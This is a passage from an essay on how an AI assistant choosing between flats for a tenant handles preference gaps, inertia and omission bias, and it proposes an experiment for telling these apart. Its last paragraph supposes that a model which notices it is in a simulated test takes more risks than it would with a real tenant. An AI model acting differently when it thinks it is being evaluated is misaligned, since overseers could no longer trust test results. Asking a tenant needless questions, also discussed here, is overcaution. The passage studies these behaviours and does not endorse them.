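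An option that is best on every admissible reading of the tenant's preferences is also at least as good as the status quo on every reading, so an assistant that met the test's condition would never move the tenant to a flat that was worse on some reading. An assistant could therefore use both standards. It would act without asking when one option is best on every reading. When an option is better than the status quo on every reading but might not be the best, it would ask only if the possible gain is worth the tenant's time.

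More importantly, Li and colleagues did not include leaving things unchanged among the four responses, and their definition of a task doesn't mark any option as the current one. For example, a group choosing an apartment doesn't already have one. A model that strongly favored the status quo could not have shown it, except perhaps by asking a question. Some of the needless questions may come from a tendency to avoid acting, and others from failing to notice that one option was acceptable whatever the answer. The results can't separate these explanations.

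The preference tasks also involve unknown preferences but no gaps, since somebody could have answered every hidden comparison. The test therefore can't show what a model does when the principal prefers neither flat and making one slightly better wouldn't change that. The kidney allocation study by Dickerson and colleagues comes closer, since some participants were undecided, but it had neither a principal nor a status quo. Neither experiment tests inertia when there is a true gap. Wang observed that researchers had not even shown that language models can distinguish a gap from indifference or uncertainty.

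### What a proper test would look like

A test of inertia on true gaps would have to begin with the principal. The tenant would compare A with S, and then A-plus with S, and only tenants who could rank neither pair would take part. The assistant would learn of these answers and then have to decide without asking. Half of the tenants, chosen at random, would start in S and the rest in A. Each way of deciding predicts a different pattern:

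| How the assistant decides | Tenant in S, offered A | Tenant in A, offered S | Tenant in S, offered A-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| One weight (w = 0.5) | Moves | Stays | Moves |
| Worst case | Stays | Moves | Stays |
| Coin for unranked flats | Half move | Half move | Half move |
| Treats A and S as equal, stays if tied | Stays | Stays | Moves |

The first column alone would be misleading, because three quite different assistants leave the tenant in S. Reversing the starting point identifies the assistant that compares worst cases. The small improvement identifies the one that mistakes a gap in preferences for indifference, because it would give notice on S for a 0.2-point gain that doesn't settle the choice for this tenant. If the assistant could also ask, the researchers could vary how long a reply would take and see whether it asked less often when the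 wait was longer.

The results in the table could reflect either inertia or omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from doing nothing less severely than equal harm from an act. An assistant with omission bias would also stay in all three cases, since staying requires no action. The researchers could separate the two by testing a lease that is about to end. An assistant that keeps the present state would sign the renewal, while one that avoids acting would let the lease lapse. The researchers could also ask some assistants "Should I move?" and others "Should I stay?", in case a model just tends to answer no.

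A model that noticed it was in a simulated test, where nobody can lose a home, might take more risks than it would with a real tenant. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new Spec says that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task shows signs of being an evaluation. He finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects rather than all effects. If a model followed the rule, its choices about a simulated lease would be better evidence of what it would do with a real one.
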